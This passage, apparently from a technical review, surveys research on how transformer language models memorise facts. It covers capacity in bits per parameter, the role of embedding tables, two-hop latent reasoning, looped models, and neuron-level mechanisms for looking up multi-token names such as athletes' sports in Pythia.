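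They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and looked for the smallest width that gave 95 per cent accuracy. With trained embeddings, this width grew as $\log N$. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly as $\sqrt N$ when the MLP had $4d$ neurons, and roughly as $N$ when the MLP had 64. In both frozen cases, the number of MLP weights grew in proportion to the number of facts, as the theory of associative memories predicts.

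Several tests confirmed that the trained embeddings held the facts. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector for its answer. The maps gave nearly perfect answers for subjects left out of the fit, but did no better than chance when the embeddings were frozen. The researchers then used the maps to replace one answer in a subject's embedding with another, changing the embedding as little as possible. The model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the other relations.

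In the most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts at once. They drew new random facts, calculated subject embeddings that encoded them, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. An MLP that had stored the old facts would have scored at chance level.

Models that were too narrow typically erred by giving the answer for the right subject but the wrong relation. At a width of 48, the model answered 59 per cent of questions correctly, and 84 per cent of its errors were of this kind, compared with 0.4 per cent if errors were random. The share was 39 per cent in a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy.

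It is less clear why training puts facts into the embeddings when the layers have room for them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise which points in a graph are neighbours. On small graphs, wide models could form an ordinary lookup table within two training steps, but after about a hundred steps their embeddings reflected the shape of the whole graph. This arrangement saves little or no space, since for graphs with about as many links as points, a lookup table takes at most twice as many bits and sometimes the same number.

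### A width that grows with the logarithm of the number of facts

Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a dataset without error. Their 11 main datasets contained 45 to 49,920 random triples, with three relations and a separate token for every entity. For each dataset, they tried 60 combinations of training settings under each of two learning-rate schedules and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times.

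The minimum width rose from about 3 to 19, following the formula

$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09,$$

where $N$ is now the number of facts. A thousandfold increase in facts therefore took less than six times the width. A statistical test rejected a power law, although the datasets with up to 6,240 facts could not distinguish between the two.

A layer has roughly $12d^2$ parameters, so by this formula this number grows only as $(\log N)^2$. Earlier experiments had found that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may be able to store substantially more than those experiments suggested.

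### Counting the embedding table

The conclusion depends on leaving out the embedding table. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers follow two conventions: Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings from a model's size, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. The choice makes little difference for a large language model. With $d = 4{,}096$, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the input and output tables together make up about 6 per cent of the parameters. In the experiments of Basareh and colleagues, the embedding table makes up as much as 99 per cent, as their own figures show:

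| Facts | Minimum width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter, without the table | Bits per parameter, with the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.2 |

The 4,617 parameters outside the table cannot hold the 700,000 bits of the largest dataset. Even if each were a 32-bit number used entirely for facts, more than three quarters of the information would have to be in the table.

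A fixed number of bits per parameter also explains why the embedding width grows only with the logarithm of the number of entities. Each of the 16,640 entities in this dataset is the subject of three facts, which take $3\log_2 16{,}640 \approx 42$ bits. Its embedding has 19 coordinates, so each coordinate holds about 2.2 bits. Every new entity brings its own embedding, which provides most of the space for its facts. The width only has to grow because each answer becomes a choice among more entities, which takes $\log_2$ of their number in bits. The total number of parameters still grows in proportion to the information stored.

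Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but spread them over fewer entities and more relations, which shrank the embedding table. The minimum width then rose sharply. The parameter counts and bits in this table follow from their widths:

| Entities | Relations | Minimum width | Parameters in the table | Parameters in the layer | Bits per parameter, with the table |
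|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 55,300 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 47,200 | 3,100 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 22,500 | 17,900 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 8,600 | 25,000 | 1.8 |

As the table shrank, the layer grew to compensate, and overall capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter. The logarithmic law therefore reflects a change in where the facts are stored rather than an increase in total capacity.

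One result could still point to a higher capacity. The newer OLMo-3 architecture, which has a gated MLP, needed a width of only 6 to store 6,240 facts, while GPT-2 needed 14.3. For OLMo-3, that is about 5.3 bits per parameter if the model uses one embedding table for both input and output, or 2.7 if it uses two.

### Why other experiments found linear laws

Most of the experiments that found linear laws used a fixed vocabulary. Lu and colleagues used the tokenizer of an existing language model, Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies containing only 3,275 different tokens, and Morris and colleagues used random strings drawn from 2,048 tokens. With a fixed vocabulary, new facts add no rows to the embedding table. If the width grew only as $\log N$, the number of parameters would grow at most as $(\log N)^2$, while the information in the facts grows at least in proportion to $N$. Each parameter would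 eventually have to store more bits than it has, so the logarithmic law must fail at some $N$, however long the model is trained.

The clearest case is *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, where the vocabulary has only two symbols. Its models memorised random 100-bit sequences, and their capacity grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. To locate the memories, the researchers trained a one-layer model on one set of sequences and then on another, and it forgot the first set. Restoring the MLP weights from before the second round of training raised accuracy on the first set above chance, which suggests that the MLP had stored at least part of it.

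Embedding parameters can store about as much information as other parameters, even when the vocabulary is fixed. In the smallest model of Morris and colleagues, the embedding table accounts for about 65,500 of 80,400 parameters. The model stored 4.2 bits per parameter, slightly more than the average for larger models, whose tables make up a much smaller share of their parameters. If the table's parameters were left out of the count, the figure would be about 23 bits per parameter.

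Basareh and colleagues instead attribute the linear laws to too little training and tuning. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the minimum width grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$. The number of parameters in the layer therefore grew as about $N^{1.5}$, which is worse than linear. Random batches also caused sudden jumps in the loss, so the researchers used every fact in every training step. The number of steps needed rose steeply near the minimum width.

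These results show that poor training wastes capacity, which may explain some of the low figures in earlier studies. But even with thorough tuning, capacity levelled off at about 2.2 bits per parameter once the table was included. The width follows a logarithm because the vocabulary grows.

### Adding layers

Basareh and colleagues also fixed the width at 8 and added layers. One layer memorised 730 facts and 16 layers memorised 4,850, only 6.6 times as many. The measurements fit either a logarithm of the number of layers or that number raised to the power 0.65, but not a straight line.

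Counting bits also explains most of this shortfall. Each entity still has an embedding of eight numbers, but each answer takes more bits as the number of entities grows, so the layers must store more of each fact. If the parameters hold an average of 2.1 bits each, one layer should be enough for about 790 facts and 16 layers for about 5,600, close to the measured values.

Limited training may account for the rest. One-layer models typically needed half of the allowed training steps, while deeper ones needed 77 to 91 per cent, so Basareh and colleagues expect that more training could raise the capacity of deep models.

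### Signs of the same structure in pretrained models

Language models have a fixed vocabulary, and most names consist of several tokens that also occur in other names. An obscure person therefore has no embedding of their own in which the model could store facts about them.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. When each word was a token, linear maps from the embeddings of the words in a name gave the right answer for 71 per cent of the facts about subjects that were not used to fit the maps. In a similar experiment where each name was a single token, the figure was over 97 per cent.

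They then fitted such maps to five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this time at every layer. At the best layer, the maps ranked the first token of the right answer above every other token in the vocabulary for 58 to 66 per cent of facts about people and 33 to 46 per cent of facts about films.

Another language model, Claude, had compiled these facts, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts from Wikidata. For each model, they kept only the facts it could recall. The maps were right 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy was about 85 per cent for the languages a person speaks and 30 to 40 per cent for place of birth.

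These results are weaker evidence than the experiments on random facts. General patterns, such as names that are typical of one country, can raise a map's accuracy, and Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether the pretrained models use the same information to answer. The answers were much easier to read from the middle and later layers than from the input embeddings, so the layers of pretrained models probably still do much of the lookup, with the list of answers forming in a subject's vector as it passes through them.

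## Experiments on the cost of combining facts

A transformer that answers two-hop questions in a single pass may have to store each fact twice, because its layers run in a fixed order. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this by measuring how much information models of different sizes could store.

### Counting copies

The researchers generated profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations to other people, such as "mother" and "boss", and four properties, such as birth city, all chosen at random. They then trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about these people, with one single-fact question for every ten two-hop questions.

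The number of bits a model needs depends on how it finds its answers. With 10,000 people, naming one of them takes 13.3 bits. Counting only the relations, the three possible methods need these amounts:

| Method | Bits | Parameters, at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Two copies of each fact, one for each hop | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
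| Every two-hop answer stored separately | 38 million | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues could not observe the copies directly, so they plotted stored information against model size three times, assuming a different one of these methods each time. Under the right assumption, the slope should match the capacity for single facts, about 2 bits per parameter. For a model with 2.3 million parameters that answers every question, counting each fact once gives 1 bit per parameter, counting it twice gives 2, and counting every answer separately gives 17, so only the assumption of two copies matches.

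For models that make mistakes, they used the two-hop answers to infer the probability of getting each hop right. If the hops succeed independently, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 must get each hop right with a probability of about 0.5.

Without chain of thought, assuming two copies fitted the results far better than either alternative. However, the plots were curved. For each dataset, the smallest models did little better than chance, larger ones came close to 2 bits per parameter, and the curve flattened once a model had learned nearly all the facts. The assumed capacity of 2 bits per parameter is also uncertain, because models trained only on single facts with the same settings stored about 1.6. If that is the true capacity, a count of nearly 2 implies about 1.6 copies of each fact. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models store extra copies than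 that they store exactly two.

When the models wrote down the intermediate person first, they stored more than they could have if each fact had needed two copies. This is consistent with storing each fact once, as the theory of written intermediate answers predicts.

A second test supports the same explanation. Every fact appeared as a single-fact question, but Johnston and colleagues kept some facts out of one position in the two-hop training questions. For example, a model might learn who Bob's mother is without ever seeing a two-hop question that begins with Bob's mother. Without chain of thought, the models failed on all questions that used a fact in its withheld position, but they could answer new combinations of facts that had each appeared in the right position. Separate copies would produce this result, since the first-hop copy is trained only on questions in which the fact comes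 first.

Chain of thought gave less consistent results here. The models always handled facts that were new to the second position, never handled people who were new to the first, and handled the other cases only sometimes. A model that needs only one copy of a fact may still be unable to use it in every position.

### Small models that memorise the answers

With four relations per person instead of 17, small models did not combine facts. They stored the two-hop answers separately, hardly learned the single facts, and failed on every question they had not seen. Storing each fact twice would have taken half as many bits as storing every answer separately.

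Johnston and colleagues suggest that the models get stuck because of the order in which they learn. With fewer relations there were fewer distinct two-hop questions, so each came up 2.5 times as often as a single-fact question. Memorising two-hop answers was therefore the quickest way to lower the loss, and the models kept memorising them until they had no capacity left. Learning the single facts would then have meant forgetting some of those answers, which would have raised the loss before composition could lower it.

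The researchers also looked for the intermediate person inside the models with linear probes, which are linear maps trained to read information from a network's internal vectors, but the probes did not confirm the other results. For two models of 890,000 parameters, the best probe did better on the model that memorised answers, with a loss of 4.64, than on the one that appeared to combine facts, with a loss of 5.46. Guessing gives 6.47. On a model of 13.6 million parameters that also appeared to combine facts, probes found an arbitrary relation of the first person almost as well as the intermediate person, with losses of 3.76 and 3.67. If Bob's vector already lists all his relations, as in the experiments with trained embeddings, a probe can find his mother whether or not the model uses her to answer.

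### Rules that save space

Some combined facts can reduce the capacity needed for storage. In one dataset from Basareh and colleagues, the third of three relations always follows from the other two, as "grandmother" might follow from "mother" and "parent". When the dataset had 360 facts or more, one-layer transformers could memorise it with a smaller width than they needed for a random dataset of the same size. As with symmetric relations, this advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size.

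A model that fully used the two-hop rule would need to store only two thirds of the facts. But a model could also save space more simply by sharing answers, because people with the same mother have the same grandmother. Only about 63 per cent of the entities in this dataset serve as the intermediate step for anyone, so this would save about 12 per cent. Basareh and colleagues tested only facts from the training data, so their result does not establish that the models looked up one fact and then the other.

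### The smallest model that can complete a graph

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, found a much lower number, about 0.008 bits per parameter. They trained models on knowledge graphs, which are collections of entities linked by relations. Hidden rules generated some of the links. For example, if A is a neighbour of B and B is located in C, then A is located in C. They tested the models with ten-option questions about links that were missing from the training data but followed from it. The models never saw the rules, so they had to infer them as well as apply them.

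For each model size, Wang and colleagues recorded the lowest test loss at any point in training. The smallest sufficient size is the parameter count of the smallest model whose lowest test loss is within a small tolerance of the best for any size. Larger models can do equally well, but they overfit if trained for too long. At a fixed late stage of training, the test loss therefore first falls with model size and then rises.

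They compared this size with the graph search entropy, which measures how many choices someone would face when wandering through the graph at random:

$$H(G) = N_e\,\big(\log_2\lambda + H^r(G)\big).$$

Here $N_e$ is the number of entities, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked. The term $\log_2\lambda$ is the greatest average uncertainty, in bits per step, that any random walk on the graph can have about the next entity. The second term is the uncertainty about the relation that the same walk follows:

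$$H^r(G) = -\sum_i \rho_i \sum_r S_{ir}\log_2 S_{ir},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of time the walk spends at entity $i$, and $S_{ir}$ is the probability that it leaves along relation $r$.

If every entity has eight outgoing links, each with a different relation and a different target, both terms equal 3 bits. A graph with 10,000 such entities has a graph search entropy of 60,000 bits.

Across synthetic graphs, the smallest sufficient model size rose roughly linearly with this entropy ($R^2 = 0.85$), by about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per added parameter. The line also closely predicted the measured size for FB15K-237, a graph of 310,116 real facts. Adding entities, relations or facts raised the required size, but the number of rules had little effect.

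The figures of 2 bits per parameter for lookup and 0.008 for reasoning measure different kinds of bits, so their ratio doesn't show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as lookup. The example graph has 80,000 links, and recording where they all lead takes about 1.06 million bits, nearly 18 times its graph search entropy. At 124 parameters per bit of that entropy, a model for this graph would need 7.4 million parameters. If this model stored every link, it would hold 0.14 bits of facts per parameter.

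The remaining difference from 2 bits also reflects more than the difficulty of reasoning. Wang and colleagues stopped training after 10,000 steps, or about 100 exposures per fact for a graph of 100,000 facts, and ordinary lookup also falls well short of 2 bits after that many exposures. They chose the model that was best at inferring missing links, whereas capacity experiments look for the one that stores the most training facts. They attribute the low figure to both the difficulty of reasoning and the different definition of entropy.

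### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times, so one copy of a fact could be used for both hops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measured storage and composition separately in such models. On invented biographies, looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Looping greatly improved accuracy on arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, which the models had to solve without writing intermediate steps. A two-layer model got 7.5 per cent right when it applied its layers once and 78 per cent when it applied them six times. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation as the six-loop model, got 35 per cent.

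Looping alone does not always enable a model to combine facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, taught models single facts about two groups of 500 entities, but two-hop questions about only one group. On two-hop questions about the other group, an ordinary eight-layer transformer and a plain looped one never scored above 1.2 per cent. Zhang and Chen suggest that the looped model fails because its layers learn from single facts to look up an entity from its embedding, but on the second pass the intermediate entity is present only as part of a hidden vector.

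The paper's own looped models, called Baton, turn the intermediate answer back into an embedding before the second pass. When the training loss covered only the final answers, two of the three versions correctly answered almost every question about the second group. When the loss covered every token, as in ordinary language models, the best version's average accuracy peaked at 78 per cent and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

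Other looped models have done better, scoring between 54 and 84 per cent on the hardest set of new combinations in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports about 95 per cent for a design that also feeds embeddings back, but the same design failed in Zhang and Chen's experiments. Zhang and Chen attribute the failure to a shortcut that lets the model copy its first-pass answer. They also note that even plain looped models can succeed when given many more two-hop examples per fact.

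### When space is not the problem

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught large pretrained models 1,386 invented facts about who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. The models recalled the facts almost perfectly and could combine them when using chain of thought. Without it, they did no better than chance on new two-hop questions. Limited storage can't explain this failure, because 1,386 facts take up a negligible part of the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

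The order of the layers did not explain the failure either. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues enforced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only in the early layers and the second facts only in the middle ones. Accuracy stayed near chance, but this training also damaged recall of the single facts, which weakens the test. Like Zhang and Chen, they suspect that the vector a model produces for an answer does not work well as the key for the next lookup.

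The same Llama model did combine facts when it had learned one of them in its original training. For example, after it learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly, well above chance. It also did better than chance when both facts were invented but appeared together in the same training document or in the prompt.

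Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Allen-Zhu gave newly pretrained models three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years gives 33 per cent accuracy. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 per cent, while smaller models stayed close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the larger models' advantage. The test involves no stored facts, so it measures only the ability to follow a link from one person to another.

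Storing facts twice, as the small models of Johnston and colleagues appear to do, would at most double the space the facts take. The other failures suggest that the harder part is learning to use the answer from one lookup as the key for the next. Learning this takes many examples, and *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that the number grows exponentially with the number of hops.

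Large commercial models have partly learned this for well-known facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. When the models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-hop and 34 per cent of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent. These models may have learned well-known facts in both positions, because such facts appear in many contexts during training and the models have ample room to store a second copy.

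## How early layers look up names made of several tokens

A language model receives the name "Michael Jordan" as two tokens that each occur in many other names, so it has to recognise the combination before it can retrieve facts about the person.

### The Michael Duncan problem

Attention copies the vector for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so the next MLP layers receive roughly the sum of the two. Suppose a linear reader, such as a neuron before its activation function, should give basketball players a score $s$ above 1. Because each name's score is the sum of its tokens' scores,

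$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

If both real players score above 1, at least one of the swapped names must also score above 1. The same kind of equation prevented a linear memory from storing where Ann and Bob were born and where they work.

A neuron can avoid the problem by acting as an AND gate, $\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$. But a separate neuron for every person would be as wasteful as a separate neuron for every fact.

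In December 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, which investigates how a pretrained model looks up names made of several tokens. They prompted Pythia 2.8B, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model, for the sport each of 1,500 athletes plays: baseball, basketball or American football. By disabling parts of the model, they narrowed the lookup for two-token names to five MLP layers (2 to 6, counting from 0). This extracted model takes the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and outputs three numbers that indicate the sport. It was right for 86 per cent of the names in a filtered dataset.

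The five layers have about 50,000 neurons and roughly 250 million weights. The 1,500 choices among three sports contain at most 2,400 bits, so these facts take up almost none of the layers' capacity. The same neurons must also handle everything else the layers do.

### Combining in one step, or hashing first

The team tested two explanations. In one, single-step combination, each neuron responds to several athletes. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan switches on if the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan, so it also responds to Tim Jordan. But each athlete activates a different set of neurons, whose outputs add up for the correct facts while their individual errors mostly cancel. One MLP layer would be enough, and the same neurons would supply every fact about an athlete.

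The other explanation is hashing followed by lookup. In computing, a hash function turns similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. The first few layers would likewise turn each sum of tokens into a vector nearly orthogonal to the vector for any other name, even one that shares a token. Later layers would use this vector as a lookup key. A single neuron could then respond to all basketball players but not to Michael Duncan, and different neurons could store different facts about the same person.

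A pure hashing stage would contain no knowledge about athletes. It would treat real and invented names alike, and a probe could not recover an athlete's sport from its output. The strong forms of both explanations make predictions that tests on the extracted model can disprove.

### Evidence against a single step

If every neuron worked directly from the tokens, the five layers would not depend on each other's outputs. The researchers cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what one passed to the other with its average over many names. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This contradicts only the simplest version of the idea that neurons work directly from the tokens, because layer 2 might make some fixed change that later layers rely on, such as doubling the surname's vector.

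The next test used nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall. The researchers disabled the neurons one at a time and recorded the effect on each fact. Single-step combination predicts that neurons that matter for one fact should matter for the others too, but the effects were almost uncorrelated across facts. The only moderate correlation was between the year of Jordan's NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The prediction clearly failed, though the test covered only one athlete.

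A third test measured where the model first combines the two names. For any quantity inside the model, let $E$ be its average over a group of names. The researchers calculated

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither name}).$$

This measure is 0 if the two tokens' separate contributions simply add, 1 for an AND gate and −1 for an OR gate. They computed it just before and just after each neuron's activation function, so that they counted only combinations the neuron made itself and not ones it amplified from an earlier layer. Then they weighted each neuron by its direct effect on an attention head that later reads off the sport.

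For the median athlete, combinations made by these neurons themselves accounted for about 23 per cent of the total effect, so most of the effect seems to pass through at least one intermediate step. The researchers were cautious about this result because it involves differences of differences and many choices about which neurons to include.

They also found a neuron in layer 5 that, 89 per cent of the time, is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport. When they fixed it at its average value, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, meaning that the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. The neuron therefore has a noticeable effect, but the model still mostly works without it.

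The baseball neuron partly amplifies what earlier layers have found, since its input weights overlap with the direction that represents baseball. After the researchers removed this overlap, the neuron still ranked the baseball player higher 83 per cent of the time, so it also contributes to the lookup. On Wikipedia text, it also responds to the word "External" in "External Links".

### Evidence on hashing

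The pure hashing hypothesis also failed. The researchers trained linear probes to read the sport from the model's internal vector after each layer, and tested them on athletes not used in training. The probes were right about 50 per cent of the time on the plain sum of tokens, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, because some name tokens hint at a sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. Hashing without any knowledge of athletes would not have produced this gradual rise. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1, which is not part of the extracted model.

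However, the layers do separate names that share tokens. For pairs such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the researchers averaged a layer's outputs for the two real names, then did the same for the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The two averages would be equal if the layer were linear. The researchers divided the distance between these averages by the distance they found when they replaced the swapped names with arbitrary unknown names. A ratio near 1 means that the average for the swapped names is as far from the real names' average as the average for unknown names is.

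Most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training made the layers better at separating names. The separation was about as strong when all the names were unknown, as hashing predicts. In the running vector, which still contains the original sum, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

All these results are consistent with a weaker version of hashing followed by lookup, in which the early layers separate names and also begin to add information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. Google DeepMind found this version extremely hard to test. In one experiment, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be written as a combination of the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron still did better than chance on the remainder, but this isn't clear evidence that it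 recognised individual players, because the vectors are noisy and a trace of a direction shared by all baseball players could have survived the removal.

Engineers can also build hashing and lookup into a model. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues added a large table of vectors and used a fixed hash of the last few tokens to select which entries to retrieve. The model then retrieves unrelated entries for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" without using its MLP layers, although two names can occasionally collide.

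### Whether there is a mechanism to find

The Google DeepMind team concluded that it had mostly failed to explain how the five layers work, and argued in a companion article that a full explanation may not exist. The team distinguishes macrofeatures, which many examples share, from microfeatures, which are specific to one example, such as "this is Michael Jordan". An image-recognition network can build its answer from macrofeatures such as edges and shapes. If facts follow no rule, no macrofeature helps to predict the answer, so the intermediate steps cannot be useful general concepts.

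Each neuron then acts as its own lookup table. It might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other numbers for everyone else. The network adds up the outputs of thousands of these tables, and training only has to make the total highest for the right sport. On this view, the complete list of athletes and their sports is the only exact explanation of what the network does.

The argument is convincing for random facts, but it does not rule out a neuron or direction that identifies one person, because that is a microfeature. The neurons could also be organised in a recognisable way even if none of them has a meaning of its own. Real facts are not entirely random, since the last token of a name alone gives some information about the sport, and cultural origin may give more.

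### Eight athletes in six neurons

A small network can use the same neuron to recognize several names and still reject mixed-up ones. Suppose it must accept the names of eight athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan, and reject every other combination of the same first names and surnames. One solution gives each athlete a three-digit binary code, such as 000 for Babe Ruth, 001 for Peyton Manning and 111 for Michael Jordan. It uses two neurons for each digit, one for the four athletes with a 0 in that place and one for the four with a 1.

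A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its four athletes, adds 1 if the surname does, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It therefore outputs 1 only if both names match its digit. The network adds up all six outputs, subtracts 2.5 and accepts the name if the result is positive:

| Name | Matching digits | Final score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 | −0.5 | no |
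| Babe Jordan | 0 | −2.5 | no |

This is a small example of single-step combination. Each neuron also activates for wrong names, but only a real athlete's name activates three neurons. With $n$ athletes, the network needs $2\log_2 n$ neurons, or 12 for 64 people. It has $4n\log_2 n$ input weights, so the number of weights still grows at the same rate as the counting bound.

An alternative design needs only two neurons for any number of athletes. It gives the two parts of each name opposite scores, such as +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. One neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(s)$ and the other $\text{ReLU}(-s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the two scores. Both output zero for a real name, but Peyton Ruth has a sum of 1, which activates the first neuron. The design uses fewer neurons by storing the names in the digits of its weights, which must encode $n$ different scores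 for $n$ athletes.

The two-neuron network can detect that Babe Ruth is famous, but its output does not identify him, so later layers could not use it to look up his sport. The network also fails when athletes share names. If the list contains Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson, then Jordan and Johnson must have the same score, and so must Michael and Magic. The scores for "Magic Jordan" then cancel too, so the network accepts that name even though it is not on the list. The basic six-neuron design also assumes that no two athletes share a name.

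A six-neuron network trained on the eight names used both methods. A couple of its neurons responded to matching names, while others formed pairs in which the scores of real names cancelled.

### Writing the weights by hand

In a harder version of the task, random pairs of tokens have random labels, and each token can occur in many pairs. Small one-layer transformers learned 60 to 373 per cent more pairs with an MLP layer than without one. When researchers replaced attention with a sum of the two token vectors, the networks did as well or better. Attention therefore seems to do little more here than combine the two tokens, much as in the first layers of Pythia.

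Researchers tested how well they understood this kind of storage by trying to set the weights without training. In their network, each token adds a number to every ReLU neuron's input, and an output matrix turns the neurons' activity into a score for each label. The network had fewer neurons than tokens. With more neurons than tokens, a different design can store every possible pair, but it seems unlike anything training would find.

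Their method assigns each label several neurons, some of them shared with other labels, and keeps all of them silent when the label is correct. Each of these neurons lowers the label's score when it is active, so the right label scores exactly 0. A wrong label scores below 0 if at least one of its neurons is active. The method relies on silence because silent neurons all output exactly 0. Active neurons differ in strength, so if activity signalled the correct label instead, a few strong neurons could make a wrong label win.

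The basketball players show why one neuron per label is not enough. A neuron with weights of −1 for Michael, +1 for Jordan, +1 for Tim and −1 for Duncan receives an input of 0 for both real players, 2 for Tim Jordan and −2 for Michael Duncan. It activates only for Tim Jordan, so its output is the same for Michael Duncan as for the real players. A second neuron with the opposite signs activates only for Michael Duncan. Together, the two neurons give "basketball" a score of 0 for the real players and −2 for both swapped names.

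With thousands of pairs, such exact choices are rarely possible, so the method fills in each neuron's weights by a simple procedure:

1. List all the pairs for which the neuron must be silent.
2. Give a weight of −1 to the tokens that occur most often in each position on this list.
3. If neither token of a listed pair has received −1, set both to 0.
4. Give every remaining token +1, so that the neuron is active for as many other pairs as possible.

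The largest input that a listed pair can produce is $-1 + 1 = 0$, so the neuron always stays silent when it should.

When 90 per cent of the answers had to be right, the number of pairs the hand-coded networks could store grew as their width to the power 1.93, compared with 1.97 for trained networks. The number of weights grows as the square of the width, so capacity was nearly proportional to the number of weights for both. But the hand-coded networks stored about 9.7 times fewer pairs than the trained ones. Training only the output matrix reduced the gap to a factor of about 3.5, which suggests that much of the gap came from the crude output weights.

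When every answer had to be right, trained networks stored about 27 times as many pairs as the hand-coded networks at one network size, and the gap widened as the networks grew. AI agents given the same problem have since found hand-coded weights that perform about as well as trained ones, though these results are early.

Hand-built and trained networks could have equal capacity and still work differently. Trained networks seem to represent a label by a pattern of active neurons instead of silent ones, and their weights take a continuous range of values instead of only −1, 0 and 1. Other hand-built memories, including the MLP layers of Garcia and colleagues, also fall short of trained ones. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), a small network learned a random table of bits at about 2 bits per parameter, while the best construction reached 1.58. The trained solution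 was spread over nearly all the neurons.

### Neurons tied to one entity

Storage in some language models may be less diffuse than this. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain contains "grandmother cells", single neurons that each stand for one person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for similar neurons in seven language models, using 200 well-known people, places and other entities.

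For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each neuron's activity to a standardised value $z$, which measures how far it lies from the neuron's average on unrelated text, and ranked the neurons by

$$\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

A neuron ranks high if it responds to the name strongly and consistently, whatever the prompt asks about. For 99 per cent of the entities, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers.

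The researchers then multiplied the activity of the top neuron for Barack Obama by −3. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12 per cent of its normal level on their scale, while recall of facts about Trump hardly changed. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the top neuron had a clear effect on that entity without disrupting the model. However, multiplying by a negative number makes the neuron push the model away from the entity instead of just switching the neuron off, so the test does not establish that the model would lose the facts without the neuron.

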